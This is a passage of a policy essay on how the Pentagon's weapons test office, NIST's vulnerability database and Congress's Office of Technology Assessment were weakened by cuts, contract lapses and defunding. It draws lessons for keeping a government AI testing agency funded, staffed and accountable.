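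Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the auditors identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But a weakened tester finds fewer faults, so the lack of known failures is poor evidence that the cuts did no harm.

Congress responded with more specific rules in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* now requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. Until 30 September 2027, it also bars the Secretary from shrinking seven named activities, including the Cyber Assessment Program, without sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. These rules didn't cause the partial recovery in staffing, because the office had already reached 45 posts by September 2025. Congress also asked for a report on how the cuts had affected testing,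 but the office missed the 60-day deadline and hadn't delivered the report by May 2026.

In July 2026 the office removed reports covering 25 years from its public website, and reading them now requires a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, published copies and argued that the removal appears to break federal law. Outsiders can preserve old reports this way but can't obtain new ones. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter asking Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

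A law on AI testing would therefore offer more protection if it set duties outsiders can check, such as a number of tests, a deadline or a named programme. It would also have to deal with access, because CAISI still needs developers' consent. Access is less of a problem for DOT&E because the Pentagon controls the weapons it buys and existing law lets DOT&E see the department's test records.

### Dependence on one contract

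The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is NIST's public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. The flaws come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE runs for CISA. NVD analysts add details such as how severe each flaw is and which product versions it affects, in a format that security tools can read. NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for these analysts.

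The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how that arrangement failed. The contractor became ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses when a larger company bought it in January 2021. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half the database's funding, but did not renew its support for 2024. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities.

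The contract lapsed in February 2024, and analysis of new flaws almost stopped. NIST's leaders took more than a month to find additional money, and the agency didn't sign a new contract until May. The new team wasn't fully trained until November.

NIST kept the database throughout but lost the trained people who maintained it. An agency that owns its AI tests could have the same problem. If a new contractor needs six months to learn how to maintain a cyber range, a range that stays useful for six months will be obsolete by the time the team is ready. But an AI testing agency can prepare by finishing a test before the next model arrives, whereas NVD analysts couldn't assess a flaw before someone reported it.

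The other programmes also depend on outside contractors. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When Hegseth's order interrupted its contract, DOT&E staff lost access to the central data for about two months. In April 2025, CISA extended the contract for the CVE list about a day before it would have expired. A lapse would have cut off the NVD's main source of new entries. MITRE was still running the list in May 2026.

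Two contractors would give an AI testing agency some protection, but only if both had people who knew the tests. For classified work, both would also need security clearances and secure computers, so keeping a second team ready would be expensive. It would be cheaper to have government staff run each test periodically, so that they could take over while the agency found a new contractor.

### Work that outgrew the money

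NIST promised to clear the NVD backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog stood at about 13,000 unprocessed flaws in June, so NIST needed to process roughly 6,200 a month, but it had never managed more than 5,000. The inspector general calculated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000.

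The workload was also growing. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, almost ten times as many as a decade earlier. At 5,000 a month, NIST could at best keep up with the new flaws, without reducing the backlog.

The delays affected some flaws that attackers were already using. CISA lists such flaws, and federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix them. The inspector general judged that NIST should process each one within one weekday, but NIST was late for 34% of the 226 cases in the sample.

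Other organisations filled part of the gap. CISA started its own analysis programme in May 2024, and by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations taking part in the CVE programme supplied their own severity scores. Some users turned to commercial products. But CISA and NIST didn't coordinate, and they duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, wasting about $200,000 of NIST's money. NIST declined to import CISA's analysis until March 2025 because its system couldn't show which agency had done the work.

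CISA stopped identifying affected products in December 2024, partly because the job took so long. That left NIST as the only government source for this work, the most laborious part of the analysis. Something similar could happen if a government stopped testing AI for dangerous capabilities, because private evaluators could continue public hacking tests but not classified ones.

The inspector general wanted NIST to stop recalculating severity scores that others had already supplied. Three of the inspector general's specialists scored a sample of 69 flaws, with two assessing each flaw, and the pairs agreed on only eight. An AI model was about as inconsistent. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check their scores. In AI tests that rely on human judgement, a new team may also mark answers differently from the old one, so it would need to re-mark some old answers before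 anyone could compare its scores with earlier results.

NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but disputed the report's account of its legal duties. Its lawyers listed laws that they said require this kind of work. The inspector general replied that those laws don't name the database and generally don't specify how NIST must run it. In April 2026 NIST announced it would analyse only flaws that met new criteria. Two months later it was still preparing a strategy, according to ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026).

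An AI testing agency could also reduce its workload by testing only the most capable models or covering fewer dangers, but it could tolerate less delay. A late analysis of a software flaw can still help anyone who hasn't fixed it. A test finished after a model's release can inform later safeguards but not the decision to release the model.

### A law without money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. OTA studied technologies rather than testing products, so it resembles an AI testing agency less than the other three programmes. In its last year it had about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million, according to AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007).

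When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, their leaders promised to abolish the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a plan to shrink government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Congress stopped funding the office that year but did not repeal the law that created it. Harvard's Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the closure a "largely symbolic" attempt to save money.

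The replacement for OTA came slowly. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019, less than one a year. OTA produced about 750 publications, but many were papers rather than full assessments, so the totals aren't directly comparable. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology office, which planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

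GAO's work then became a reason not to revive OTA. A 2019 study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It didn't evaluate reopening OTA because GAO had already built up this capability. The House voted $6 million to restart the office in 2020, but the final budget gave it nothing and added $40 million for GAO, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports. OTA still existed in law but had no money or staff.

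CAISSI has the opposite problem, because it has funding but no founding law. If Congress stopped funding it, the damage would come faster than it did at OTA. A good study of a technology can stay useful for years, but after even one year without funding, an AI testing centre might have no cyber range hard enough to challenge the latest models.

### Users who can defend a test

People outside government could see the NVD failing because anyone could count its unprocessed entries. In April 2024, two months after the contract lapsed, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary. Their organiser said that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department replied. The inspector general didn't begin an evaluation until June 2025. Public pressure brought scrutiny but not a quick repair, even though about 300,000 users visited the database in a month.

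Outsiders would find it harder to defend secret AI tests from cuts. The NSA's cyber benchmark could fall behind the best models without anyone outside the government noticing. The officials who see the results might notice, but they may also control the budget or dislike the findings.

OTA's main users, members of Congress, had that kind of power over it because they voted on its funding. Some of them also resented its work on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. At a hearing in December 2019, Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, cited a 1984 accusation that OTA had leaked sensitive information about the plan. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, replied that reading OTA's report could have saved taxpayers $25 billion. Physics Today presents the exchange as evidence of a lasting partisan divide over the office. An AI testing centre could lose support in the same way if its findings embarrassed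 a powerful company or delayed a model that the military wanted.

Unlike OTA, an AI testing centre has wealthy companies among its users, and OpenAI already lobbies on CAISSI's behalf. But developers have more reason to defend the centre's budget than to defend a test that might delay their next release.
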